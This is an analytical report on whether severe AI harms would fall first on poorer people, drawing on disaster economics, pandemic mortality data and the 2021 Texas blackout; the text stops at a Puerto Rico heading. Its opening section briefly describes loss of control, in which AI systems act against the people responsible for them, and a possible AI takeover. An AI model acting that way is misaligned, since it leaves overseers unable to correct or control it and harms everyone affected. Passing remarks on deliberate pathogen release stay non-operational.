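# Whether severe AI harms would fall first on the economically marginal

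## What would it mean for AI harms to fall first on the economically marginal?

Severe AI harm is large-scale death, injury, destitution or lasting loss of rights that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes much worse. One view is that this harm would fall first on the economically marginal, meaning people in rich and poor countries who have low or unstable income, few savings and weak access to insurance, public services or political influence. Debate about severe AI harm tends instead to treat humanity as a single victim. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, object that discussion of very capable AI often treats its social effects as the same for every population.

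The claim that severe AI harms would fall first on the economically marginal is harder to test than it seems, because "first" has several meanings and a group can be first in one sense and last in another. The claim seems almost obvious because poor people fare badly in most disasters.

### Three routes to harm

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance to write malware or design a pathogen. It can happen even when the system works as its makers intended. With AI, one motivated person can attempt what once took a team of experts.

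Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways that are hard to stop. A system may pursue a goal its developers never meant to give it, so this can happen even if nobody wants it and the system isn't hostile to anyone.

In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. This can happen through many separate decisions to use AI where people used to be necessary, even if every AI system behaves as intended, and it has no obvious starting date.

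In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and expect most real cases to involve more than one.

A full catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Any lesser harm counts as "before" it, whether or not it leads to a full catastrophe. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and they cite the Black Death as an example. An AI disaster could therefore affect hundreds of millions of people and still fall short of a full catastrophe.

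The boundary depends on permanence, which people living through a disaster may be unable to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes severity depend partly on whether the capacity to recover survives, and that may become clear only later. Restricting the question to harm before a full catastrophe still makes sense, because extinction would kill everyone, leaving little inequality in the harm, and some writers think an AI takeover would also hit rich and poor alike.

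### Four meanings of "first"

A flood could reach a town's expensive waterfront houses in the morning and the poor district behind them in the evening, so the rich would suffer first that day. Over ten years, though, residents of the poor district may face far more floods, because the drains there fail in ordinary heavy rain. A single flood may also destroy half of what a family in that district owns, but only a few per cent of what a waterfront family owns. Two years later, the poorer family may still be in debt, while the waterfront family has a new kitchen paid for by its insurer.

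The story contains four separate claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

- *Earliest in time*: the harm reaches the group before it reaches others. The evidence is dates.
- *Most likely per person*: a member of the group runs a higher chance of harm than a member of another group. The evidence is rates per head, since a large group can supply most of the victims at quite ordinary odds.
- *Largest loss relative to means*: the group loses a bigger share of its income, wealth or health.
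- *Slowest recovery*: the group takes longest to get back to where it was, or never does.

Order in time is closest to the everyday meaning of "first", but in some ways it matters least. A delay helps people who are harmed later only if they can use it to move away, stock up or learn from the early victims. The order of harms is also hard to observe in what the United Nations calls a slow-onset disaster, one that emerges gradually, such as a drought. Gradual disempowerment would be a disaster of this kind.

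In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, too, the earliest harm and the harm that is hardest to reverse fall on different groups. Lechuga López and Lara expect AI to displace routine office work early, because that work already runs through standardised digital systems. They worry most about informal workers and small producers in the Global South, whose identities, transactions and output leave few records that a machine can check. Once AI systems decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts, these people could lose access to all three well before any robot can do their jobs. This loss would be the hardest to reverse, because people without credit or contracts produce even fewer records, which would exclude them further. Lechuga López and Lara support this conjecture with signs from current AI use, but they do not test it.

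### Who counts as economically marginal

Income alone is a poor guide to who is economically marginal. A pensioner on a small income who owns her house, has public health care and lives near her children is protected in ways that a better-paid delivery rider may not be. The rider's pay can stop at any time, and he may have no sick pay or savings. Both count as poor on some measures, but the rider is more marginal.

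Researchers can also compare people within countries or across the world. Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017) do both in *Unbreakable*, a World Bank study of natural disasters. In their main model, the poor are the bottom fifth of each country by consumption, so Denmark has the same proportion of poor people as Malawi. To estimate the effect of disasters on extreme poverty, they use a fixed line of $1.90 a day, and hardly anyone in Denmark falls below it.

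AI harms could fall first on the economically marginal within countries but not between countries, or the reverse. For example, a hazard might ruin the poorest households in rich countries that depend on digital infrastructure while sparing poorer countries that have little of it. National averages also hide differences within poor countries. Lechuga López and Lara expect well-connected elites in the Global South to stay inside the AI economy while their poorer compatriots drop out of it.

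People also move in and out of this group. Hallegatte and colleagues report that 45 per cent of poor households in Senegal escaped poverty between 2006 and 2011, while 40 per cent of non-poor households fell into it. Households hit by a natural disaster were 25 per cent more likely to fall into poverty. Some of the people left destitute by an AI disaster would have been getting by the year before.

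### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and adaptive capacity

Disaster researchers break risk into parts to see where groups differ. One part is the *hazard*, the damaging event or process itself, such as a virus, a blackout or a new machine. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) includes human activities in its definition of a hazard, so the term covers hazards that people create with AI. The definition excludes armed conflict, so this research is of little use for studying AI weapons in war.

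*Exposure* is the chance that the hazard reaches a given person or group. *Vulnerability* is how much they lose if it does. *Adaptive capacity* is their means of recovering from the loss, such as savings, transferable skills, and other jobs nearby.

Poor people are often more exposed to natural hazards, lose more of what they have, and find it harder to recover. Hallegatte and colleagues found that poor people in Panama and Zimbabwe are over 50 per cent more likely than the average person to be exposed to floods. When a disaster strikes, poor people lose two to three times as large a share of their wealth as others do. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6 per cent of the very poor sought government support, compared with almost 90 per cent of the well-off.

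The pattern does not always hold. PreventionWeb, the UN disaster office's information site, describes susceptibility to harm as "often, but not always" associated with particular groups. Evidence on one part of risk also cannot substitute for evidence on another. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues, 2025), a study of 132 countries, found no correlation between a population's ability to absorb losses without a fall in well-being and its exposure or vulnerability to the hazards.

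Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought this scheme into AI safety with a simple formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. At a chemical plant, for example, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from any town reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that if people lost control of a strong AI system, the ability to cope might be zero. If it were, savings and insurance, which leave the rich much better off than the poor after a flood, would protect nobody, though they would still protect people who have them in less extreme cases.

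Exposure needs some rethinking for AI, because it often depends on what people rely on, whereas exposure to floods depends mostly on where they live. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring how well a country could withstand AI risks, includes among its possible signs of vulnerability a high national reliance on digital services and a large share of people living on less than $2.15 a day. Rich countries tend to score badly on reliance and poor countries on poverty, so combining the two into a single national score would hide this difference.

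Expert opinion does not settle the question either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Over three rounds, the experts could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. They judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data the least. But "affected stakeholders" covers members of the public, consumers and employees in general, without separating rich from poor. The experts also rated sectors, and those ratings are mild evidence against the claim that harms would fall first on the economically marginal. They rated information, finance and national security most vulnerable, while agriculture and food service, which employ many low-paid people, scored lower because they use less AI.

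Part of the difficulty is that sources define key terms differently. Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together, so a high rating can mean that harm is likely, that it would be grave, or both. *Vulnerability* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines it as any condition that makes people more susceptible to a hazard. Gandhi and colleagues use "coping capacity" for what helps in the immediate aftermath and "adaptive capacity" for longer-term policies.

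Keeping exposure and vulnerability apart matters because they can point to different victims. Suppose that in a given year an AI-related hazard has a 0.6 chance of reaching an office worker, who would lose a tenth of her yearly income. The same hazard has a 0.2 chance of reaching a street vendor, who would lose half of his. Multiplying chance by loss gives the expected loss:

| | Exposure | Loss if hit (share of income) | Expected loss |
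|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Street vendor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The office worker is three times as likely to suffer harm, yet the vendor's expected loss is two-thirds larger. The vendor's exposure would have to fall to 0.12 before their expected losses were equal. A count of victims would therefore make the hazard look like mainly a problem for office workers, even though the vendors who were harmed would be worse off. The table also leaves out time. If the office worker finds a new job in two months while the vendor loses his pitch permanently, the gap between them is wider than the difference between 0.06 and 0.10.

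### Asset loss and well-being loss

The losses discussed so far have been shares of income. Official damage figures are usually in money, which introduces its own bias. An *asset loss* is the value of what a disaster destroys. A *well-being loss* is the resulting damage to people's lives, which depends on who bore the loss and what they had left.

Suppose two households, one living on $3,000 a year and the other on $100,000, each lose $1,500. Their asset losses are identical, but comparing their well-being losses requires a rule for how much well-being a given income provides. Economists often use the logarithm of income, under which halving any income reduces well-being by the same amount.

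- Household on $3,000: ln(3,000) − ln(1,500) = 0.693
- Household on $100,000: ln(100,000) − ln(98,500) = 0.0151

The poorer household loses about 46 times as much well-being as the richer one. This is mostly because a dollar is worth 33 times as much to the poorer household to begin with. The rest of the difference arises because each dollar it loses makes the next one more valuable to it. The richer household would have to lose $50,000 to suffer equally. Relief that returned half the money to the poorer household would undo about 58 per cent of its well-being loss.

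The figure of 46 depends on the assumption that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If a dollar did everyone the same amount of good, the ratio would be 1. Under a steeper rule that economists also use, where well-being is minus one divided by income, it would be about 2,200. Equity weights, which multiply a loss by more when a poorer person bears it, depend on the same kind of assumption.

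*Unbreakable* applies this reasoning to floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis in 117 countries. Hallegatte and colleagues start from asset losses and work out how much income each group loses. They then estimate how far consumption falls once savings, money from relatives and public support have offset part of that loss. They convert the fall in consumption into a loss of well-being, giving a dollar more weight when a poor person loses it. By this measure, asset losses of $327 billion a year result in well-being losses equivalent to a $520 billion drop in consumption.

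The poorest fifth of each country's people bear 11 per cent of the asset losses and 47 per cent of the well-being losses. Those shares imply that a dollar of damage does about seven times as much harm in the poorest fifth as among everyone else. In the newer model by Middelanis and colleagues, the shares are 9 and 33 per cent, a ratio of about five. Low-income countries in that model also take 56 per cent longer to recover than high-income ones.

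These results support two meanings of "first", that the poor lose more relative to their means and that they recover more slowly. They don't show who suffers earliest. The poorest fifth lose the most well-being per person, but the other four-fifths together still bear more than half of the total loss in both models. Part of the result also follows from the weight the models give to a poor person's dollar. *Unbreakable* leaves out deaths, injuries and psychological damage, which would be central to many AI disasters.

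Even so, the choice of measure can change which policy looks better. Hallegatte and colleagues compare two ways of cutting the share of the population exposed to natural hazards by 5 per cent. Protecting only people in the poorest fifth would avoid $7 billion of asset losses and $40 billion of well-being losses a year, compared with $19 billion and $22 billion for protecting only people in the richer four-fifths. A government that counted only asset losses would therefore protect the richer group.

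The same bias can enter the study of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. A loss of $1,500 for each of 67 million households would cross the dollar threshold whether those households live on $3,000 a year or $100,000.

### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence compares richer and poorer people who faced the same hazard, using their incomes from before the event. Disasters make people poor, so if a survey a year later finds many poor people among the victims, their poverty may be a result of the disaster rather than a reason it harmed them.

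The claim would gain support if poorer people had a higher chance of harm, a larger proportional loss or a longer recovery, and if the gap persisted among people of the same age and health. Adjusting for location is trickier because it can remove some of the effect in question. If poor people live on a floodplain because the land is cheap, for example, living there is part of how poverty harms them.

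Most of the available evidence comes from pandemics, blackouts, earlier automation and similar events, so it must also apply to AI to be useful here. How well it applies differs among the three routes. A criminal with an AI tool chooses victims, unlike a flood, and may prefer people with money to steal. An engineered virus, once it was spreading, would behave more like the natural hazards already studied. Where AI changes who is harmed, past disasters are a weak guide to exposure, though they may still be a good guide to what happens afterwards to people without savings.

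The claim would be weakened if better-off people both faced the hazard more often and lost a larger share of what they have, as might happen if AI took over professional work while manual jobs survived. It would also be weakened if harm were about equal across income levels, or if age or geography predicted harm and income did not improve the prediction. Finding that economically marginal people are less likely to be harmed but slower to recover would refute the claim if it concerns the likelihood of harm, but support it if it concerns recovery.

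When drought struck rural Ethiopia in 2005 and 2011, farmers in a public safety-net programme had consumption losses 25 per cent lower than other farmers, according to Hallegatte and colleagues. This is evidence against the idea that the order in which people suffer is fixed, though it is compatible with poor people suffering first where nobody protects them.

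## Do pandemics reach the poor first?

Pandemics provide good evidence because the same new virus reaches rich and poor people within a few months, and many governments have registered deaths for more than a century. In both the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 and the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer people generally died at higher rates than richer people in the same places. But they did not always catch the virus first, and in early 2020 better-off people often did.

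### Income and death in 1918–20

In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) estimated how many people a virus like that of 1918 would kill today. They used death registers from places that had kept good ones, which CIDRAP News lists as 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces (*Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, 2006). For each place they calculated excess mortality, the death rate in the pandemic years minus the normal rate in the years around them. It ranged from 0.25 per cent of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8 per cent in India's Central Provinces and Berar, a 31-fold difference.

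Murray and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how excess mortality varied with income per head and distance from the equator. Distance from the equator made no significant difference, so they left it out of their projection. Income accounted for about half of the variation in excess mortality. Where income was 10 per cent higher, excess mortality was 9 to 10 per cent lower, which implies that a place twice as rich would have had roughly half the excess mortality.

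They applied this relationship to the incomes and populations of 2004 and estimated that a similar virus would kill 62 million people, with a range of 51 to 81 million. Developing countries would have 96 per cent of the deaths. About 85 per cent of the world's people lived in those countries, so the difference in risk is smaller than their share of deaths suggests. The projected death rate per head is about four times as high in developing countries as in developed ones.

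Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, cautioned against relying on wealth for protection. In a commentary in the same issue of the *Lancet*, he noted that the projection puts mortality in the developed world at a third of its 1918 level, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". He also thought poor countries might do worse than in 1918. Minkel reports in *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* that Ferguson was concerned HIV and malaria could make people there more susceptible.

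The method gives 297,000 deaths for the United States, but the US government expected 1.9 million from a similar virus. Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told CIDRAP News that rich countries had almost no spare hospital capacity and depended on imported medicines and just-in-time deliveries. He thought people who could grow their own food might cope better with shortages.

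A comparison of places cannot establish that poorer people within each place died more often, but research on individuals also links poverty to higher mortality. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* reviews a Norwegian study that found influenza mortality 49 per cent higher in a deprived social class than in an advantaged one.

### Who fell ill first in Bergen

Total deaths do not show who caught the virus first, but Mamelund (2018), in *1918 pandemic morbidity*, found evidence in an overlooked survey from Bergen, Norway. In eight randomly chosen boroughs, nurses had asked a homemaker in each household who had come down with an influenza-like illness. The survey covered 10,633 people, about 12 per cent of the city's population, over three waves of the pandemic. Mamelund used the number of rooms in a home as a rough measure of wealth.

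The table gives the percentage of people who fell ill. The autumn and winter columns leave out most people who had already had the illness.

| Size of home | Summer 1918 | Autumn 1918 | Winter 1919 | All three waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 room | 27 | 15 | 11 | 45 |
| 2 rooms | 31 | 18 | 7 | 48 |
| 3 rooms | 20 | 18 | 12 | 43 |
| 4 or more rooms | 20 | 20 | 10 | 43 |

In summer, 29 per cent of people in one- and two-room homes fell ill, against 20 per cent in larger homes. In autumn the order reversed, with 16 per cent falling ill in the smaller homes and 19 per cent in the larger ones.

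The most likely reason is immunity from the first wave. Transport, hotel and industrial workers were among those who fell ill in summer, and many of them probably lived in crowded homes where the virus spread easily. Wealthier families could more often afford a summer holiday outside the city, so more of them missed the first wave and were still susceptible in autumn. School absences in Oslo are consistent with this explanation, since children from the rich west of the city missed more school because of influenza in autumn than children from the poor east.

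But immunity among people with a recorded illness cannot be the whole explanation, because the autumn figures exclude most of them. Some people in small homes may have had summer infections too mild to notice. Others may have lived among so many immune neighbours that the virus had fewer ways to reach them.

The evidence for the switch is also uneven. The summer difference is far too large to be explained by chance, but the autumn one passes only a lenient statistical test. The individual records no longer exist, so Mamelund could not adjust for age or family size. In nine US cities, poorer people had more illness in the autumn wave. Mamelund suggests that some of those cities may have had no summer wave to give the poor immunity.

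If the Bergen pattern is real, falling ill first was an advantage, because the summer wave was mild and the autumn wave was the deadliest. It did not leave the poor better off overall, since people in small homes still had more illness over all three waves, at 47 per cent against 43. The survey recorded only 72 deaths, too few to compare mortality by size of home.

### COVID-19 moves from travellers to poorer districts

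COVID-19 often arrived with people who could afford to travel. *Waves of inequality*, a study of intensive care in Sweden, describes evidence that travellers returning from the Alps brought in much of the early infection. In Chile, travellers from affluent districts introduced the virus in March 2020. *Socioeconomic status determines COVID-19 incidence and related mortality in Santiago, Chile* (Mena, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) examines the cases and deaths that followed in the capital's 34 urban municipalities, using an official index that combines income, education and health.

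In mid-March, reported cases peaked only in the rich municipalities, which also did far more testing. Several people in poor municipalities died of COVID-19 during the same period, and since death can come weeks after infection, the virus must already have been spreading there unnoticed. Mena and colleagues used deaths to estimate earlier infections and found many early infections in most municipalities. Richer residents probably caught the virus first, but by a shorter margin than the case counts suggested.

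By the winter peak, recorded infection rates were much higher in poorer districts. Vitacura, the richest municipality, never had more than 23 new cases a week per 10,000 people, while La Pintana, the poorest, reached 76. Phone data suggest that this was partly because people in richer districts stayed at home more. During the full lockdown, people in the two richest municipalities reduced their movement by up to 61 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent in the poorest, where fewer people could afford to stay at home.

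Poorer residents who caught the virus were also more likely to die. Mena and colleagues estimated the infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people who die, for four groups of municipalities. Among people under 40, it was 3.1 times as high in the poorest group as in the richest. The ratio was 1.7 for people aged 40 to 60 and 1.4 for those aged 60 to 80, and there was no clear difference among people over 80. The south and west of the city had about a quarter as many hospital beds per person as the richer east. Over 90 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in the south and west happened outside health facilities, compared with 55 per cent in the east.

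These fatality rates come from a statistical model, because Santiago had no survey of how many people had been infected. The index of district status also includes access to health care, so low status and poor care are partly linked by definition.

Many other places had a similar sequence. *Temporal Dynamics of Socioeconomic Inequalities in COVID-19 Outcomes* (Beese, Waldhauer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 46 studies from high-income countries, which made 93 comparisons over time. In 39 of these comparisons (42 per cent), better-off groups had higher rates at first and deprived groups had higher rates later. In most of the others, the gap between rich and poor persisted or grew, usually to the disadvantage of the poor. Stockholm may be an exception. *The geography of COVID-19 in Sweden* reports that the city's lowest-income neighbourhoods already had more cases by week 15 of 2020, though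 richer residents could have had more cases before then.

Restrictions seem to have widened the gap in some cities. In the Toronto area, *Mobility changes following COVID-19 stay-at-home policies varied by socioeconomic measures* found that case numbers diverged rapidly after the first restrictions, with more cases in neighbourhoods that were poorer or had more essential workers. In New York, *High-income ZIP codes in New York City demonstrate higher case rates* found more recorded cases in rich areas between the main waves, but the highest death rates in poor areas both during and between waves. Recorded cases depend on who gets tested, so deaths are better evidence of who suffered most.

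### Crowded homes and jobs outside the home

Antibody surveys avoid much of the problem with testing, because they sample people whether or not they have had symptoms. *Does Mobility Explain Why Slums Were Hit Harder by COVID-19 in Mumbai* (Sheng, Malani and colleagues, 2021) cites a July 2020 survey that found antibodies in about 55 per cent of Mumbai's slum residents, 3.2 times the proportion elsewhere in the city. Scroll.in reports that by early August, testing had detected only about 2 per cent of the city's infections, and an even smaller share in the slums.

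The Johns Hopkins paper *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in slums and non-slums of Mumbai, India* identifies lower participation outside the slums as a possible source of bias in the survey. But people outside the slums who refused would have had to be infected at a far higher rate than their neighbours who took part to close the threefold gap between slums and non-slums.

Using smartphone locations in Mumbai, Sheng and colleagues found no significant difference in movement between slums and other areas before the survey. This gives little support to the idea that the virus spread faster in slums because residents had to keep going out. Lockdown itself may have sped up the spread there by keeping people together in crowded, single-room homes with shared toilets and taps. The phone data make this explanation more plausible by weakening the other one, but they do not test it directly.

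India may also have had a switch like Bergen's. Cases surged in Mumbai's high-rises after a festival in late August and early September 2020, according to ThePrint. George and Inbaraj (2021) wrote in the letter *Re: George et al.* that India's second wave mainly affected the middle and upper classes, probably because the urban poor had already caught the virus. They had studied one slum in Bengaluru, and acknowledged that a survey of 24 others in the city had found antibodies in only 20 per cent of residents. Weak detection in slums could also have made the second wave there look smaller than it was.

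COVID-19 death rates also differed by job. The Office for National Statistics counted deaths among people aged 20 to 64 in England and Wales from March to December 2020. Among men in elementary occupations, such as cleaning, packing and security work, 66 in every 100,000 died with COVID-19, compared with 18 among men in professional jobs. The rate was 110 for male care workers and about 101 for both male taxi drivers and male security guards.

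An earlier ONS bulletin, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) related deaths by occupation, before and during lockdown* (2020), separated deaths by likely date of infection. Lockdown reduced death rates in every occupational group. Male managers' death rate went from about average before lockdown to below average during it, while the rates for men in elementary, caring, factory and skilled trade jobs stayed above average throughout. This is consistent with managers being able to work from home while the others could not.

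But ONS adjusted only for age, and cautioned that the differences might not come from exposure at work. Adjusting for region, ethnicity, education and living conditions shrinks many of these differences considerably. Low-paid workers often live in crowded homes and have poorer health, so their jobs can look more dangerous than they are.

*Excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic among Californians* (Chen, Glymour and colleagues, 2021) used deaths from all causes, a count that does not depend on COVID-19 testing. *Occupational Stressors and Access to COVID-19 Resources* gives its estimates as 91 excess deaths per 100,000 workers in transport and logistics, 83 in facilities work, and 75 in food and agriculture.

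### Old age and vaccines

Most of the COVID-19 deaths that governments had recorded by the end of May 2020 were in Europe and the United States, so the disease at first appeared to hit rich countries hardest. Those places had early outbreaks and good records, but they also had many old people, who were far more likely to die once infected. The median age was 45 in Italy and 16 in Niger.

The World Health Organization later estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had about 15 per cent of them, close to their share of the world's population. Low-income countries had 4 per cent, less than half of their share, and middle-income countries had the rest. Many low-income countries register few deaths, so their figure relies heavily on modelling. Even so, the pattern is very different from the one Murray and colleagues had projected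 from the 1918 influenza pandemic, in which death rates were far higher in poorer countries. The deaths in their projection were concentrated among young adults, so having a young population did not protect poor countries as it did against Covid-19.

Vaccines then reached people in richer countries first. Murray had expected this in 2006, when he told Minkel that most vaccines, antiviral drugs and antibiotics "aren't really going to reach the lowest income countries". Rich governments ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and began using them in December 2020. In mid-January 2021, the head of the World Health Organization said that 49 higher-income countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given 25 doses in total. By the end of that year, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one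 dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

This delay caused fewer deaths because low-income countries have young populations. A virus that killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, would have made the same delay much deadlier.

### Was the Black Death selective?

The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, is a harder test because it killed perhaps a third to a half of the population and doctors had no effective treatment. English records suggest that it killed a smaller share of the wealthy, although chroniclers often wrote that it spared no rank. About 27 per cent of the landholders who held their estates directly from the king died in the first outbreak, whereas death rates of 40 to 60 per cent were common among tenants on manors. The wealthy could leave infected towns, and their stone houses may have harboured fewer rats. But the two groups differed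 in age and region, and some historians still regard the first outbreak as largely indiscriminate.

In 2008, the bioarchaeologists Sharon DeWitte and James Wood compared skeletons from a London plague cemetery with those from earlier medieval cemeteries. They found that people whose bones had marks of earlier illness or poor nutrition were more likely to die of plague than healthier people, though this difference was probably smaller than in normal times. The marks are a measure of frailty, and a rich person could have them after a sickly childhood. The Black Death may therefore have been deadlier for frail people without being much deadlier for the poor.

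The English labourers who survived also earned higher wages, because employers were short of workers. Even if the poor died at higher rates, those who survived fared better afterwards than the landowners who had to pay them.

### What would carry over to an engineered pathogen?

No study cleanly separates the effects of exposure, prior health and treatment on the gap in deaths. The Mumbai survey is the clearest evidence for exposure, because antibody tests can detect past infection even in people who never became ill. The fatality rates from Santiago reflect both prior health and treatment, since both affect whether an infected person survives. The London skeletons are evidence about prior health from a time when treatment made no difference. These three causes would not all matter equally if someone released an engineered pathogen, perhaps with help from AI.

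Someone who released a pathogen deliberately would choose where the outbreak began. The 2001 anthrax letters went to news organisations and two US senators. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but a contagious pathogen would soon move beyond its first victims. A release at an international airport might infect business travellers first, but spacious homes, savings and remote work would then protect better-off people much as they did in 2020. Cash relief could give poorer people some of that protection by letting them stay at home.

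These advantages matter less if the pathogen is so contagious that almost nobody can avoid it. If 90 per cent of rich people caught it, the infection rate among the poor could be at most 11 per cent higher, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. In Mumbai, only about 17 per cent of people outside the slums had antibodies, which left room for a threefold gap between them and slum residents.

The same arithmetic limits the effect of prior health. If a pathogen killed 70 per cent of the healthy people it infected, frail people could be at most 1.43 times as likely to die. The 3.1-fold difference among younger people in Santiago could not occur with a disease that killed more than about a third of infected people in the richest districts. Murray and colleagues expected the next influenza pandemic to fall overwhelmingly on the developing world "irrespective of the lethality of the virus". This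 would still be true of an extremely lethal virus that infected everyone, but only because most people live there. The developing world's share of deaths would fall from 96 per cent towards 85 per cent, its share of the population.

Treatment would make little difference at first if no existing drug or vaccine worked, and an attacker might design the pathogen to ensure this. The inequality would return once a vaccine or drug was available, since rich countries could again buy the first doses. The number of extra deaths among the poor would then depend on how much of the outbreak was still to come. A fast pathogen could infect most people before the first dose was ready, but a slower one would leave months in which people in rich countries were vaccinated while people elsewhere were still waiting.

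## Who suffers first when power, water and payment systems fail?

A power cut directly affects only people who use the grid, unlike a virus, which can reach anyone. The people who lose power, those who suffer most without it and those who get it back last may be different groups. Records of blackouts and software failures make it possible to identify each group separately. AI caused none of the failures in this section, but they are the closest available evidence of what might happen if AI-run infrastructure broke down.

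### Who lost power in Texas

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during record cold, power plants across Texas began to fail just as demand for heating soared. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to cut off customers because the whole grid could otherwise have gone down for weeks. About 4.5 million customers lost power. Utilities usually rotate such cuts, and the Texas Tribune (2021) reported that they had planned for 45 minutes at a time, but some homes went without power for days.

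In the Texas blackouts, a neighbourhood's chance of losing power depended partly on which circuit it was on. Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, explain that a hospital often shares a circuit with the homes around it, so a utility that keeps the hospital's power on also keeps it on for those homes. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told them that the circuits without critical facilities tend to have more low-income residents.

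Skibell and Lee found no significant correlation between income and loss of power across the whole territory of Austin's utility. On the morning of 16 February, 8 per cent of customers in downtown Austin had no power, compared with 62 to 77 per cent in two nearby areas that have historically been home to poor Black and Latino residents. But in other areas, including some wealthy suburbs, 89 to 100 per cent had none.

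Researchers who looked beyond Austin disagree about income. Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used night-time satellite images of the whole state. They counted a place as having lost power if it was far dimmer than usual, then matched these places with census data on small neighbourhoods. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, had no outage records for the Houston area, so they used falls in mobile phone activity instead. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, analysed a telephone survey of 753 households in eight metropolitan areas.

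| Study | By income | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 22–24% of people lost power at every income level | 33% lost power in areas with the most minority residents, 18–19% in mostly white areas |
| Lee and colleagues | Median income was $40,853 in the worst-hit areas and $56,429 in the county | The median Black share was 20% in the worst-hit areas and 12% in the county |
| Grineski and colleagues | No significant link with hours lost | Black households lost 59 hours, white households 35 |

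The findings on income conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues' worst-hit areas were the 106 of 786 census tracts where phone activity almost vanished. Poorer people could be over-represented in those tracts even if they were no more likely than others to lose power at all. Phone activity also falls when people leave home or can't charge their phones, so it may partly measure how well they coped. Lee and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of income from that of race.

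When Shah and colleagues compared neighbourhoods within the same county, richer areas were slightly more likely to lose power. Each extra $10,000 of median income raised the odds by 7.8 per cent. For example, that would raise the share of people losing power in a neighbourhood from 23 per cent to about 24.4 per cent.

The survey by Grineski and colleagues may understate the role of income, because their model held home ownership constant. Renters went without power for 41 hours on average and owners for 32, and poorer people are more likely to rent. However, this difference was not significant in some of their checks.

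Income alone was a poor guide to who lost power in Texas. The evidence for a racial gap is stronger, though the size of the gap is uncertain. An earlier version of the satellite study, published by The Rockefeller Foundation, gave figures of 47 per cent for areas with many minority residents and 10 to 11 per cent for mostly white areas, a much wider gap than in the final version.

### Cold homes and lost wages

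The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 of them resulted from exposure to cold, and most of the hypothermia victims were 60 or older. Another 25 people died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they lost dialysis or oxygen treatment, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Grineski and colleagues cite an estimate of 700 deaths, including indirect causes.

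These figures don't include the victims' incomes, but a blackout probably does more harm in a poor household. Older, badly insulated homes cool quickly. A family with savings can buy a generator or move to a hotel, whereas low-income households in Texas already spend about 10 per cent of their income on energy, compared with 3 per cent for richer households. Poor people are also more likely to have illnesses that make cold or interrupted treatment dangerous.

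People who lose mains power can poison themselves with carbon monoxide if they burn fuel indoors for heat or run a generator in a closed space. ProPublica reported that more than 1,400 people sought urgent care for such poisoning during the Texas outage. Black, Hispanic and Asian Texans made up 72 per cent of the cases and 57 per cent of the population, so their rate per head was nearly twice that of other Texans.

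The water supply failed too, because treatment plants lost power and pipes froze. *Boil water notices as health-risk communication* reports that nearly 15 million Texans had their drinking water disrupted and that officials issued 1,105 notices to boil it. Households that cooked with electricity could not boil water while their power was out.

Lee and colleagues found that low-income areas of Houston produced more calls to the city's helpline about water problems, after adjusting for population and land area. These calls are an imperfect measure of burst pipes, since some people would have called a plumber instead.

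Repairs can take a large share of a small income. Gavino Fernandez, who lost power for four days in East Austin, told Skibell and Lee that burst pipes had done about $1,700 of damage. For someone living on $20,000 a year, that is about a month's income. In a subsidised housing complex elsewhere in the city, a family with nowhere else to go stayed in their flat while workers tore out the floors. They could not use the kitchen, so they had to buy restaurant meals.

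Lost wages add to the cost. Salaried office workers are usually paid when their office closes, but a cleaner who can't reach a client's house earns nothing. The Texas Tribune described a household that lived on cleaning and babysitting jobs and was already behind on its utility bills.

### Who waited longest in Puerto Rico

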